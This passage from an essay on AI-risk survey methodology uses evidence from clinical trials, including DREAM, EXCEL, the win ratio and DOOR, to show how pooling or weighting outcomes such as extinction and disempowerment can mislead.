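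Readers can't use the 28% and 23% as the probabilities of the slow and rapid progress scenarios, so they can't use these figures to combine the panel's 2026 forecasts of catastrophe under each scenario into one overall probability.

### Definition effects and format effects

The table compares the size of these effects with what happens when researchers change the event itself. All figures are medians.

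| Change | Respondents | Lower answer | Higher answer | Higher ÷ lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause: AI advances → loss of control | AI researchers, 2023 | 5% | 10% | 2 |
| Event by 2100: extinction → over 10% of humanity dead | Tournament experts, 2022 | 6% | 20% | 3.3 |
| Event by 2100: extinction → over 10% of humanity dead | Superforecasters, 2022 | 1% | 9% | 9 |
| AI event by 2050: over 10% of humanity dead, under rapid progress → 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage | Expert panel, 2026 | 5% | 62% | 12 |
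| Format: "1 in X" with examples → percentage | College graduates | 1 in 15 million | 5% | 750,000 |

The Forecasting Research Institute's two rows from the 2022 tournament, which cover catastrophes from any cause, are for different events, so the answers ought to differ. The 5% and 62% that the institute found in 2026 are also for different events, although part of the gap reflects the assumption of rapid progress behind the 5%. These differences suggest that forecasters pay attention to large changes in a definition. The first and last rows are more troubling, because the researchers gave a higher number for a narrower event and the graduates gave two very different numbers for the same event.

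As a ratio, the format effect is tens of thousands of times larger than any of the others. In percentage points, however, changing the format moved the median by only 5, while changing the event from a global catastrophe to a smaller disaster moved it by 57. Definitions are therefore the main concern when two surveys both collect percentages and get answers well above 1%. For very small estimates, such as the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction from AI, the format could matter more than the definition. Ratios between such estimates deserve little weight until someone repeats the odds experiment with forecasters and experts.

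## When does combining outcomes mislead? The evidence from clinical trials

Medical researchers have argued for more than twenty years about composite outcomes, which they call composite endpoints. Heart trials typically combine death, heart attack and stroke into one outcome. *Making Sense of Composite Endpoints in Clinical Research* (2023) says such measures are rare outside medicine and economics, so most of the evidence on when they mislead comes from clinical trials.

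### Why trials combine outcomes

Trials combine outcomes mainly because of sample size. A trial can detect a treatment's effect on deaths only if enough patients die. *Composite end points and competing risks analysis* (Dayan, Grant and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from the treatment of severe heart attacks. In a 1986 trial, 13% of patients in the comparison group died in hospital. At that rate, a trial would need 3,028 patients for a 90% chance of detecting a 30% cut in deaths. By 1993 a better drug had reduced mortality to 6.3%, and the same trial would need 6,276 patients, or 63,282 to detect a more realistic 10% cut. Counting heart attacks and strokes as well as deaths produces more events, so the trial can be smaller or shorter.

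With a composite, researchers also do not have to choose one outcome or test several. If they test four independent outcomes, each with a 5% risk of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. A single test of the composite keeps the risk at 5%.

Death also prevents other events. A drug that killed patients early could appear to prevent diabetes, because some would die before developing it. Including death in the composite removes that false benefit. Extinction creates the same problem for AI surveys, because humanity can't be disempowered once it is extinct. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone might therefore give a low probability of disempowerment, and a reader who saw only that number would think them an optimist.

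### Diabetes or death

*Effect of rosiglitazone on the frequency of diabetes in patients* (DREAM Trial Investigators, 2006) reports a trial of rosiglitazone in 5,269 people at high risk of type 2 diabetes. Over a median of three years, 11.6% of those on the drug developed diabetes or died, compared with 26.0% of those on a placebo. The hazard ratio, which compares the rates at which an event happens in two groups, was 0.40. The investigators concluded that the drug reduces the risk of "diabetes or death by 60%".

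Nearly all of that reduction was in diabetes, which had a hazard ratio of 0.38. For death the ratio was 0.91, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true values compatible with the data) from 0.55 to 1.49, so the drug could have cut deaths by almost half or raised them by almost half. Of the 992 people who had a composite event, 938 developed diabetes and 63 died, so nine did both. A ratio of 0.91 implies roughly 30 deaths in the drug group and 33 in the comparison group. The drug group therefore had 380 fewer people with a composite event but only about three fewer deaths.

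The investigators reported both components and explained that they had included death because people who die might develop diabetes at a different rate from survivors. A careful reader would not be misled, but someone who saw only the 60% figure could easily think the drug saved lives. The composite also left out heart failure, which developed in 14 people on the drug and two on the placebo.

### Death, heart attack or stroke

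In DREAM, the composite showed a large benefit that barely involved deaths. The EXCEL trial had the opposite pattern. It compared stents, which hold the artery open, with bypass surgery in 1,905 patients with narrowing of the left main coronary artery. The primary outcome was death, heart attack or stroke.

*Beyond CABG vs. PCI* (2026) reports that after five years, the composite outcome was 2.8 percentage points more common in the stent group than in the surgery group, with a confidence interval from 0.9 points less common to 6.5 points more. The trial therefore found no clear difference in the composite outcome. But 13.0% of the stent group had died, compared with 9.9% of the surgery group, and the confidence interval for that 3.1-point difference ran from 0.2 to 6.1, which excludes zero.

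The composite counts everyone who died plus everyone who had a heart attack or stroke and survived. Deaths were 3.1 points more common in the stent group, but the composite was 2.8 points more common, so patients who survived a heart attack or stroke must have been about 0.3 points less common in that group. Adding these patients slightly reduced the difference between the groups and widened the interval from 5.9 points to 7.4, so pooling made a difference harder to detect in this trial.

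The result also depended on what counted as a heart attack. Both procedures can damage heart muscle, and the trial's protocol counted the damage as a heart attack only if a blood marker rose far above normal, with the same threshold for both treatments. The Third Universal Definition, a widely used alternative, accepts smaller rises but requires other evidence that the heart was short of blood, and its criteria differ between the procedures. Cardiovascular News' *EXCEL analysis supports protocol definition of procedural myocardial infarction* gives the rates of these procedural heart attacks under each definition:

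| Definition | After stents | After surgery |
|---|---|---|
| EXCEL protocol | 3.6% | 6.1% |
| Third Universal Definition, depending on the blood marker | 3.3–4.6% | 1.4–3.5% |

Under the protocol definition, the composite was similarly common in both groups. Under the universal definition, it was more common after stents.

In December 2019, the BBC said leaked data showed that stent patients were 80% more likely to have a heart attack under the universal definition (Gene Emery). The secretary general of the European Association for Cardio-Thoracic Surgery said that some results "appear to have been concealed", and the association withdrew from guidelines that relied partly on the trial. EXCEL leadership (2019) called this account misleading and said everyone involved, including the surgeons, had agreed that the universal definition was unsuitable, partly because it used different criteria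 for the two procedures.

John Gregson and colleagues, who include EXCEL's lead investigator, later argued that each component of a composite should predict a patient's future health equally well after either treatment. Heart attacks as the protocol defined them met this standard, predicting later death after both procedures, while heart attacks under the universal definition predicted it only after surgery. The test is sensible, although the team was defending its own choice of definition. Specifying a definition in advance stops researchers from picking one after they see the results, but it doesn't make the definition right. *Beyond CABG vs. PCI* describes the debate as ongoing.

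The evidence on deaths now looks less conclusive. Cardiovascular News' *Meta-analysis shows comparable rates of mortality at 10-years* (2026) describes an analysis of 4,394 patients from EXCEL and three similar trials. Five-year mortality was 11.2% with stents and 10.2% with surgery, a difference that could easily be due to chance. At ten years it was 23.5% and 23.1%, although EXCEL supplied only five years of data. Someone who ignored EXCEL's composite and relied on its death rates might therefore also have drawn the wrong conclusion.

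### How often composites mislead

Three reviews suggest that DREAM's pattern is common and EXCEL's is rare. *Composite outcomes in randomized trials* (Freemantle and colleagues, 2003) examined 167 trials whose primary outcome was a composite that included death from any cause. The treatment had a statistically significant effect on the composite but not on deaths in 60 trials, on both in 19, and on deaths alone in six.

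The treatments in the 60 trials may still have affected deaths. Researchers choose composites partly because they can't recruit enough patients to study deaths separately, so a real effect on mortality would often fall short of statistical significance. The sizes of the effects are more informative. Ferreira-González and colleagues (2007) reviewed 114 cardiovascular trials and found that treatments reduced deaths by 8% on average, but components of minor importance to patients by 33%. The less important events also tended to be more common, so they contributed more to the composite. *Composite end points* (2007), a summary of that review, adds that only 68% of the trials reported full data for every component.

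Poor reporting makes this worse. *Definition, reporting, and interpretation of composite outcomes in clinical trials* (Cordoba et al., 2010) reviewed 40 trials and found components of unequal importance in 70% of them. Thirteen papers defined the composite differently in different places. Of the 16 trials with a significant result for the composite, 11 wrongly implied in the abstract's conclusion that the effect applied to the most important component. News reports make the same mistake when they call the AI researchers' median of 5% the chance of human extinction.

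### Three tests

Montori and colleagues (2005), in *Validity of composite end points in clinical trials*, proposed three questions for deciding whether to rely on a composite:

- Are the components of similar importance to patients?
- Do the more and less important components occur with similar frequency?
- Does the treatment have a similar effect on each?

Their example of a good composite comes from HOPE, a trial of the drug ramipril in 9,297 patients at high risk of heart problems. The drug reduced cardiovascular deaths from 8.1% to 6.1%, heart attacks from 12.3% to 9.9%, and strokes from 4.9% to 3.4%. All three outcomes are serious, none is vastly more common than the others, and the reductions (2.0, 2.4 and 1.5 points) are similar. A doctor who knew only the composite result would therefore have a fairly accurate picture of the drug's effect on each.

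A little algebra shows how the questions fit together. Take two outcomes, A and B, that can't both happen. Let p be the probability of each without treatment, r the fraction by which treatment reduces it, and L how bad the outcome is. The expected benefit of treatment is

p_A × r_A × L_A + p_B × r_B × L_B

If the outcomes are equally bad and the treatment reduces both by the same fraction, this simplifies to r × L × (p_A + p_B), so the benefit depends only on the total probability. If either condition fails, the split between A and B also matters, and the more common outcome can dominate the result. *Bias in the Composite Outcomes of Kidney-Cardio Protective Trials*, a 2026 study of 38 composites, makes the similar point that the frequency of each component determines its weight in the overall effect, however important it is to patients.

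The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) takes much the same view in *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), which is final, nonbinding guidance. The FDA accepts composites when single events are too rare for a trial of reasonable size. It warns that a composite misrepresents a drug's benefit if the components differ substantially in importance and the drug mainly affects the least important one. A drug could even improve the total while making the most serious component more common. The FDA therefore says researchers should always examine and report the results for each component.

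A breakdown of first events isn't enough, because it leaves out anything that happens to a patient afterwards. In RENAAL, a kidney-disease trial, 52% of first events were a doubling of serum creatinine (a sign of failing kidneys), 19% were end-stage kidney disease and 29% were deaths. If a patient's creatinine doubled and the patient died a year later, the breakdown would not include the death. Dayan and colleagues give an extreme example with two invented groups of 91 patients. In the control group, 49 people go to hospital within 50 days and nobody dies. In the treated group, 49 people die, all after day 100. Because the deaths come later than the hospital visits, the hazard ratio for the composite is 0.68, which appears to favour the treatment.

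### Extinction or disempowerment

The first two tests, whether the components are about equally bad and about equally likely, apply to surveys almost unchanged. The third becomes whether a policy, or a change in how AI develops, would alter both probabilities by about the same proportion.

The phrase "extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" appears to pass the test of importance, because "similarly" excludes milder forms of disempowerment, but each respondent has to decide which forms are severe enough. Some attendees at the 2026 summit on existential risk thought that permanent disempowerment need not be bad. Extinction has a clear definition, but disempowerment, like heart attack in EXCEL, has several competing ones.

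Extinction and disempowerment may well fail the frequency test, since estimates from people who separate them suggest that disempowerment is often more likely. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research expects about a quarter of AI takeovers to end in extinction. Suppose someone shares that view, puts the chance of a takeover at 20%, and counts every takeover with survivors as severe and permanent disempowerment. If they ignore other causes, they would put 5% on extinction and 15% on disempowerment.

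These numbers show what happens if the third test fails:

| | Extinction | Disempowerment | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new policy | 5% | 15% | 20% |
| A policy that halves disempowerment | 5% | 7.5% | 12.5% |
| A policy that halves extinction | 2.5% | 15% | 17.5% |
| A policy that reduces disempowerment but raises extinction | 8% | 9% | 17% |

The composite makes halving disempowerment look three times as valuable as halving extinction. It also makes the last policy look slightly better than halving extinction, even though that policy makes extinction 60% more likely. Spreading powerful AI among many rival companies and countries might be a policy of this kind. No single system could easily take control, but more people would have the means to build a weapon that could kill everyone.

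Training AI systems to care somewhat about human survival could also affect the components differently, by preventing many of the deaths from a takeover but not the takeover itself. The composite would then hardly change, because people who would have died would instead live under AI control.

### Fifty deaths or $100 billion

The expert panel's 62% was for an outcome that more clearly fails the test of importance. Treating 50 deaths and a $100 billion loss as equivalent thresholds implies that one death is as bad as losing $2 billion. Neither threshold has an upper limit, so one airliner crash and a pandemic that killed 50 million people would each count once.

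The two components are probably not equally likely. A single crash could kill 50 people, but only the costliest natural disasters cause $100 billion of damage. The panel's published medians don't show how much of the 62% each component accounts for. Policies could also easily affect the two components differently. Safety rules for self-driving vehicles would mainly prevent deaths, while backup systems for banks would mainly prevent financial losses.

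The question could still help a government estimate when AI will cause its first major accident, since either event would probably create pressure for regulation. Combining the two events works for that purpose as long as they provoke similar reactions. But the forecast would be a poor basis for estimating how many people AI will kill.

### Where the comparison with trials breaks down

The statistical reasons for combining outcomes in trials don't apply to surveys. A trial provides little information about deaths if only ten patients die, but a survey of 1,000 people gets 1,000 answers however unlikely the outcome is. Its precision depends on how many people answer and how widely their answers differ. False positives are also much less of a problem, because researchers who report three medians aren't claiming success if any one of them passes a threshold.

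Combining outcomes may still help when the probabilities are very small, because people may be especially bad at estimating them, as the experiment with percentages and odds suggests. If combining outcomes raises a typical answer from 0.1% to 5%, respondents may find the question easier to answer sensibly. But readers would still learn little about the rarer outcome from the combined answer.

Surveys also lack observed events, so combining outcomes is riskier in a survey than in a clinical trial. DREAM's readers could see that 938 people had developed diabetes and 63 had died. EXCEL's investigators could go back to their patients' records and apply another definition of heart attack, though *Revascularization strategies in Non-ST segment elevation myocardial infarction* notes that they had limited data on troponin, one of the blood markers. The 1,321 AI researchers who answered the general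 extinction question each gave a single number for two outcomes. Later analysis can't separate the two outcomes, so the FDA's advice to examine every component can be followed only if the survey asks about each one.

A survey can measure outcomes separately by adding one question, whereas a trial might need tens of thousands more patients to measure deaths separately. A longer questionnaire may put people off, however. Separate answers about extinction and disempowerment might also add up to more than the answer to a pooled question, as the Stanford students' estimates for causes of death did. This is a reason to ask some respondents the pooled question as well and measure the difference.

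### The case for pooling

Pooling makes sense when both outcomes call for the same action. A government deciding whether to require safety tests may not need to know whether an AI system that escaped human control would kill everyone or rule over them. The combined probability is all it needs if the tests would reduce both risks by the same proportion and it considers both outcomes equally bad, as the algebra above shows. The case for pooling is weaker for policies that affect the two risks differently, such as building shelters, which might help people survive a catastrophe but would do little to keep them in control.

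A question about extinction alone would also miss outcomes that many people consider just as bad. One concerned participant in the 2023 study lowered their forecast of existential catastrophe because a takeover could leave survivors. A composite that included permanent loss of control would have covered such takeovers.

The boundary between outcomes is also hard to draw. If AI systems keep a thousand people alive in a space station, humanity is not extinct, but forecasters who set the threshold at 5,000 survivors would say that it is. If AI takes control in 2040 and the last human dies in 2090, a respondent could classify the outcome as disempowerment, extinction or both. With a pooled question, respondents don't have to make these decisions, so their answers don't differ because they classify the same outcome differently.

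How much this matters depends on how likely the borderline cases are. Someone who gives 20% to the combined outcome might put 5% on clear extinction, 13% on clear disempowerment and 2% on cases they can't classify. If a survey asked this person about extinction separately, they would answer between 5% and 7%. From the combined answer alone, a reader could conclude only that the person's probability of extinction was between 0% and 20%.

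## Can outcomes of unequal severity be weighted into one number?

A component weight is a number that says how bad one outcome is compared with a reference outcome. Suppose extinction is the reference, with a weight of 1. Someone who thinks disempowerment is a third as bad would give it a weight of about 0.33. For outcomes that can't both happen, the weighted total is

score = w₁ × p₁ + w₂ × p₂ + …

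where p is the probability of each outcome and w is its weight. Surveys of AI risk rarely publish weights, but any survey that combines outcomes uses them. A question about "extinction or disempowerment" gives both outcomes a weight of 1 and everything else a weight of 0.

### Exchange rates between deaths and dollars

Composites that mix deaths with money also imply a dollar value per death. The Forecasting Research Institute's question pairs $100 billion of damage with 50 deaths, which implies $2 billion per death. The study by Saeri and colleagues pairs the same amount of damage with a million deaths, which implies $100,000 per death.

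The scale that Saeri and colleagues used implies several different prices, depending on which boundary one looks at:

| Boundary | Human harm | Financial loss | Implied price |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Substantial" begins | 1 casualty | $1 million | $1 million |
| "Severe" begins | 100 casualties | $100 million | $1 million |
| "Severe" ends | 1 million deaths | $10 billion | $10,000 |
| "Catastrophic" begins | 1 million deaths | $100 billion | $100,000 |

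After pilot testing, the team raised the "catastrophic" loss from $10 billion to $100 billion. This increased the implied dollar value of a life tenfold, although nobody had changed their view of what a life is worth.

A threshold is only a rough sign of what its designers consider equivalent, because they may pick round numbers or amounts large enough to attract a government's attention. The equivalence also applies only at the threshold, so it doesn't show how much worse a disaster far above the threshold would be.

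Saeri and colleagues also calculated a mean severity for each risk, scoring "negligible" as 1 and "catastrophic" as 5. These scores are also weights, and they make the step from "severe" to "catastrophic" the same size as the step from "negligible" to "minor". A risk certain to cause "substantial" harm would score 3, and so would one with equal chances of negligible and catastrophic harm. Dangerous capabilities, competition between AI developers, and weapons and cyberattacks all had a mean severity of 3.49, but their probabilities of catastrophe, which the study also published, were 21.5%, 16.6% and 21.0% respectively.

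### Weighted composite endpoints

Medical researchers have tried to choose weights openly. Nabipoor, Westerhout and colleagues (2023), in *The empirical estimate of the survival and variance*, set out a method that builds on earlier work by Paul Armstrong, Jeffrey Bakal and others. Each patient starts a trial with a score of 1. When something bad happens, the researchers multiply the score by one minus the weight of that event:

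S = (1 − w₁) × (1 − w₂) × …

A panel of heart specialists set the weights at 0.2 for a second heart attack, 0.3 for heart failure, 0.5 for cardiogenic shock (when the heart suddenly can't pump enough blood) and 1 for death. A patient who goes into shock and then develops heart failure has a score of (1 − 0.5) × (1 − 0.3) = 0.35. If that patient dies, the score falls to 0. Each treatment's result is the average score of its patients. A conventional composite is the special case in which every weight is 1, so a patient's first event, however mild, reduces the score to 0.

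Nabipoor and colleagues tested the method on simulated patients, using event rates based on the ASSENT-3 heart-attack trial. The weighted totals below are sums of weight times rate, which ignore the overlap when one patient has several events.

| Event | Weight | New treatment | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second heart attack | 0.2 | 6% | 3% |
| Heart failure | 0.3 | 5% | 4% |
| Cardiogenic shock | 0.5 | 4% | 5% |
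| Death | 1.0 | 3% | 6% |
| **Unweighted total** | | **18%** | **18%** |
| **Weighted total** | | **7.7%** | **10.3%** |

Without weights the treatments look identical, even though one has half as many deaths.

The calculation assumes that events are independent, but they often aren't. For example, a patient in shock is more likely to die. Reed and Gouda (2025) point out in *Expanding the use and interpretation of patient-centric cardiovascular clinical trial endpoints* that clinicians consider the risk of death when they judge how bad a heart attack is. If the trial also counts the deaths that follow, it partly counts them twice. The same could happen with AI outcomes if someone gives disempowerment a weight of 0.8 mainly because it could end in extinction, and then also includes that extinction in their probability of extinction.

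### Whose weights?

Some weights come from a calculation instead of a panel. The disability-adjusted life year (DALY) measures lost years of healthy life:

DALYs = years of life lost + disability weight × years lived with the disability

The disability weight runs from 0 for full health to 1 for a state as bad as death. *Weighted analysis of composite endpoints with simultaneous inference for flexible weight constraints* takes these values from work by Hong and colleagues on preventing heart attacks and strokes:

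| Age | Heart attack | Stroke | Death | Heart attack ÷ death | Stroke ÷ death |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.73 | 10.49 | 16.79 | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| 60 | 5.14 | 7.63 | 11.59 | 0.44 | 0.66 |
| 70 | 3.85 | 5.06 | 7.24 | 0.53 | 0.70 |

A non-fatal heart attack gets more weight relative to death in older patients because they lose fewer years by dying. So the weight depends on how much future is lost, which is also the main problem in weighting extinction.

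Patients don't necessarily agree with either panels or formulas. In one survey, 785 heart patients in Kansas City and 164 authors of major heart trials each divided 25 points among five events according to how bad they were. Rescaled to 100, the average weights were:

| | Death | Heart attack | Stroke | Repeat artery procedure | Hospital stay for chest pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 25 | 28 | 27 | 12 | 7 |
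| Trial authors | 40 | 25 | 21 | 8 | 5 |

A treatment that prevented two deaths but caused three strokes would do more good than harm by the trial authors' weights (80 points against 63), but not by the patients' weights (50 against 81).

The weights varied widely with age. Patients under 45 gave death 41 points and stroke 17, while the 39 patients aged 85 or over gave death 11 and stroke 40. Differing definitions may explain part of the gap between patients and trial authors. The survey described the events only briefly, and "heart attack" can mean anything from a small rise in a blood marker to a near-fatal collapse.

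The weights also depend on how researchers ask for them. Reed and Gouda note that when people divide a fixed number of points among events, the results depend on which events are listed and how many. They prefer best-worst scaling, in which people see several short lists and pick the most and least important item on each. In a study of 1,028 patients with an irregular heartbeat that used this method, the order of importance was the same across age, sex and racial groups, but the weights differed by sex and race. People seem to agree more easily on which outcome is worse than on how much worse it is.

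Experts in some fields can agree on how to weight outcomes. *Delphi-Consensus Weights for Ischemic and Bleeding Events* reports that experts on preventing blood clots agreed closely enough to stop after two rounds. It also says that weighting works only if people can agree on how important each component is. The experts had all treated patients with the conditions they were rating, but nobody has seen a permanent loss of human control.

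### Which forecast is more pessimistic?

Suppose forecaster A gives extinction a 2% probability and disempowerment 10%. Forecaster B gives extinction 6% and disempowerment 2%. If extinction has a weight of 1 and disempowerment a weight of w, their scores are

A: 2 + 10w

B: 6 + 2w

A's score is higher only if 8w is greater than 4, so only if w is above 0.5.

| Weight of disempowerment | A | B | More pessimistic |
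|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 6 | B |
| 0.2 | 4 | 6.4 | B |
| 0.5 | 7 | 7 | Neither |
| 1 | 12 | 8 | A |
| 2 | 22 | 10 | A |

Suppose person A gives a 2% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of disempowerment without extinction, while person B gives 6% and 2%. On a survey question about "extinction or disempowerment", A would answer 12% and B 8%, and readers would conclude that A is more worried. They would conclude the opposite from a question about extinction alone. Neither question measures how bad A and B think disempowerment would be.

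### Ranking outcomes instead

Trials have seldom used weights, partly because they are hard to agree on, according to *The win ratio in cardiology trials* (Pocock, Gregson and colleagues, 2024). Researchers who can agree only on the order of severity can compare patients in pairs. Dianne Finkelstein and David Schoenfeld published a statistical test based on such comparisons in 1999, which shows whether two treatments differ but not by how much. In 2012, Pocock and others added the win ratio, which measures the size of the difference.

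To calculate it, researchers compare every patient on the new treatment with every patient in the control group. If one of the two died first during the time when the trial was following both, the other wins. If neither died, the researchers compare the next outcome on the list, such as the time until a hospital stay, and continue until somebody wins or the list runs out. Then

win ratio = wins for the new treatment ÷ losses for the new treatment

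PARTNER, a trial of a heart-valve implant, had 179 patients in each group and so 32,041 pairs, of which only 11.7% were tied. The implant had a win ratio of 1.87, so in a randomly chosen pair without a tie, the patient with the implant had a 1.87 ÷ 2.87 = 65% chance of winning.

Ajufo, Nayak and Mehra (2023), in *Fallacies of Using the Win Ratio in Cardiovascular Trials*, object that the win ratio ignores ties and gives each level of the hierarchy equal weight. Death ranks first, but a win on death adds one to the total, the same as a win on the last item. In DAPA-MI, a trial of the drug dapagliflozin in 4,017 people who had had a heart attack, the hierarchy had seven items, from death down to losing at least 5% of body weight. The win ratio was 1.34 and highly statistically significant, but most of the advantage came from weight loss. The first four items, which included death and further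 heart attacks, contributed almost nothing. Pocock and colleagues doubt that the analysis captured a meaningful benefit.

To address ties, they recommend publishing the win difference, the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses, alongside the ratio. For PARTNER, the difference was 26.8 percentage points. They also recommend breaking the difference down by outcome, which revealed the weight loss in DAPA-MI.

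Ranking also has the opposite fault within each pair because, as Reed and Gouda point out, no number of less important events can outweigh a single more important one. A patient who had one heart attack always ranks below a patient who had several artery procedures but no heart attack.

### Ranking whole patients

*Desirability of outcome ranking* (DOOR) puts each patient's whole experience into one category before comparing anyone. Evans, Rubin and colleagues (2015), in *Desirability of Outcome Ranking (DOOR)*, give an example with five levels:

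1. The patient benefits, with no side effects.
2. The patient benefits, with some side effects.
3. The patient survives without benefit or side effects.
4. The patient survives without benefit but with side effects.
5. The patient dies.

The result is the probability that a random patient on the new treatment does better than a random patient in the control group, counting a tie as half:

P(better) + ½ × P(tie)

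When two patients in an antibiotic trial have equally good outcomes, Evans and colleagues rank the one who took antibiotics for fewer days higher. In their invented example, each of two groups has 13 patients: four cured without side effects, five cured with side effects, and four whose treatment failed. Comparing every patient in one group with every patient in the other gives 169 pairs, and the new treatment wins 109.5 of them, or 64.8%. Without the tie-breaker the figure would be exactly 50%, so the whole advantage comes from shorter courses.

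Evans and colleagues acknowledge that a treatment can do better on the overall ranking but worse on an important component, and they recommend also examining each component. The order of the levels is debatable too. They suggest that someone who is cured of a urinary infection but loses their colon to a side effect may be worse off than someone whose infection wasn't cured at first.

### Rankings that go round in circles

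A more recent criticism concerns comparisons among three or more treatments. Demler and Győrffy‐Kerekes (2026), in *Long Run Non‐Transitivity of Win Ratio and How to Rule It Out*, show that treatment A can beat B, B can beat C, and C can beat A. One of their examples works as follows if the numbers are years of survival:

- With A, patients live for 2 years (60% of them) or 5 years (40%).
- With B, they live for 1 year (30%) or 4 years (70%).
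- With C, everyone lives for 3 years.

A beats B in 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 58% of pairs, B beats C in 70%, and C beats A in 60%. This loop comes from the true pattern of survival, not chance, so a larger trial wouldn't remove it. Average survival ranks the three without a loop, at 3.2 years for A, 3.1 for B and 3 for C.

Demler and Győrffy-Kerekes also identify conditions that rule out loops, such as normally distributed survival times. Loops can't occur with only three ranked outcomes, such as extinction, disempowerment and neither, but they can with four. A weighted score can't produce loops because it gives each option its own number.

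### A win ratio for two AI scenarios

The win ratio looks attractive for AI risk because many people would accept that extinction is worse than disempowerment without being able to say how much worse. Take two scenarios:

| | Extinction | Disempowerment | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious development | 1% | 4% | 95% |
| Fast development | 3% | 7% | 90% |

Now draw one future at random from each scenario. The cautious future is better if it has neither disaster and the fast one has either, or if it has disempowerment and the fast one has extinction:

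0.95 × 0.10 + 0.04 × 0.03 = 9.62%

The fast future is better with probability

0.90 × 0.05 + 0.07 × 0.01 = 4.57%

The win ratio is 9.62 ÷ 4.57, or about 2.1. The other 85.8% of pairs are ties, nearly all because neither future contains a disaster. The win difference is about 5 percentage points. If ties count as half a win for each side, the ratio falls to 1.1.

The win ratio of 2.1 contains almost no information about how bad the disasters are. If the fast scenario had a 7% chance of extinction and a 3% chance of disempowerment, instead of the reverse, the ratio would rise only from 2.11 to 2.16, even though the chance of everyone dying would more than double. If every disaster in the original table were a hundred times less likely, the ratio would still be 2.0.

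When disasters are rare, nearly every pair with a winner compares a disaster with no disaster, so the type of disaster barely affects the ratio. The result is then close to the ratio of the two unweighted composites, here 10% ÷ 5% = 2. The method therefore gives extinction and disempowerment almost the same weight, even though it was designed to avoid choosing weights.

The effect is starker if we treat the probabilities from the two forecasters, A and B, as two possible worlds. A's world wins 7.6% of pairs and B's wins 11.1%. The win ratio favors B's world even though extinction is three times as likely there, so putting extinction at the top of the list doesn't give it priority in the result.

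### Why people disagree about the weight of disempowerment

Using the symbols from Greaves's definition of existential catastrophe, the weight of disempowerment relative to extinction is

w = (V₀ − V_D) ÷ (V₀ − V_X)

where V_D is the expected value of the future after disempowerment, and V₀ and V_X are its value as things stand and after extinction. Permanent disempowerment meets her definition if w is greater than α, the "large fraction" that must be lost.

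Much of the disagreement is about future people. On the total view in population ethics, the value of the future is the total well-being of everyone who will ever live. If a future of contented people who never regain control is worth 5 on a scale where V₀ is 100 and V_X is 0, then w is 0.95.

On person-affecting views, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody. A strict version counts only people who are alive now or will live whatever happens. If living people would lose everything they have left in extinction, and a tenth of it under comfortable AI rule, then w is 0.1. Lowering the weight from 0.95 to 0.1 changes forecaster A's score from 11.5 to 3 and B's from 7.9 to 6.2. A's forecast is therefore worse with the higher weight and B's is worse with the lower one, even though the futures being weighted are the same.

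Both views have well-known difficulties. The total view implies that an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living could be better than a smaller, flourishing one. On a strict person-affecting view, it is hard to condemn a policy that makes people miserable in 2300 if different people would have been born without it, because the miserable people would otherwise never have existed. Philosophers still disagree about the question, and surveying AI researchers won't resolve it.

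Some futures that people survive might also be worse than extinction. If AI systems kept billions of people alive in torment, V_D could be −50, and w would be 1.5. The oldest heart patients rated a stroke as worse than death, but the medical scales can't represent such outcomes. A disability weight stops at 1, and Nabipoor and colleagues' formula would give a patient a negative score.

A small chance of such futures can dominate the average. Suppose someone thinks that 95% of disempowered futures have a weight of 0.3 and the other 5% are ten times as bad as extinction. Their average weight is

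0.95 × 0.3 + 0.05 × 10 = 0.785

Without the terrible 5%, forecaster B looks more pessimistic to this person. With it, A does.

The weight given to disempowerment also depends on whether a future run by AI could have value of its own. If AI systems governed well enough for the future to be worth 100, the weight would be 0, and if they governed better than humanity would have, it would be negative. Some attendees at the February 2026 summit on existential risk thought that permanent disempowerment need not be bad, so a weight near 0 isn't only theoretical.

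The reference point would also change if AI systems had valuable lives. Suppose they replaced humanity and built a civilisation worth 60 out of 100. Extinction would then mean a loss of only 40, while a contented but stagnant human future worth 5 would still mean a loss of 95. That kind of disempowerment would have a weight of 95 ÷ 40, or about 2.4. Someone who doubts that AI systems can be conscious would keep V_X at 0 and the weight at 0.95. Fixing the weight of extinction at 1 makes the scores easier to calculate, but it hides this disagreement about how bad extinction would be.

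### A range of weights

Since no single weight would satisfy everyone, surveys could publish a probability for each outcome and show how the total changes with the weight. Christiano's 2023 estimates allow this, since they separate the death of most humans (20%) from permanent damage that most people survive (about 26%). If the death of most humans has a weight of 1, his score is

20% + w × 26%

The weighted score is 20% when w is 0, 33% when w is 0.5 and 46% when w is 1. The published 46% is therefore the score for someone who considers these outcomes equally bad.

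Separate probabilities also let some people judge how likely each outcome is and others judge how bad it would be. AI researchers may know something about how likely humans are to lose control of AI systems, but their work gives them no special authority on how bad that would be. Reed and Gouda similarly suggest that researchers could analyse the same trial data separately with patients' weights and with doctors' weights.

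They also describe summarising the uncertainty by having a computer draw many sets of weights and event rates at random and count how often one treatment comes out ahead. When the weights reflect moral disagreement, the result depends heavily on the range they are drawn from. If w is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, forecaster A scores higher in half of the draws. If the range is 0.2 to 0.6, A scores higher in a quarter of them. Reporting the crossover point, 0.5, is more informative, because readers can decide for themselves whether their own w is above or below it.

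Reporting a single score instead of a range would move the choice of weight from the reader to whoever designed the survey, usually without explanation, and the disagreement would remain. A range, though, may be too wide to help anyone. A government may not be able to choose a policy based on "between 20% and 46%", and journalists would probably quote the top of the range anyway.

The weight often makes no difference to the ranking. Fast development has higher probabilities of both extinction and disempowerment than cautious development, so it scores worse at any weight of 0 or more. The crossover point, the weight at which the ranking reverses, matters only when one option has a higher probability of extinction and the other has a higher probability of disempowerment. Readers can tell which case applies only if the survey publishes both probabilities.

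Published medians aren't enough to calculate a median weighted score, because the median of respondents' weighted scores can differ from the score calculated from the median probabilities. The median for "either outcome" can likewise differ from the sum of the separate medians. Means don't have this problem, as long as everyone uses the same weight and the outcomes can't overlap. Researchers who report medians would therefore need to calculate each respondent's score before taking the median, or release the anonymised answers so that others can.

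## What set of outcomes should a survey ask about?

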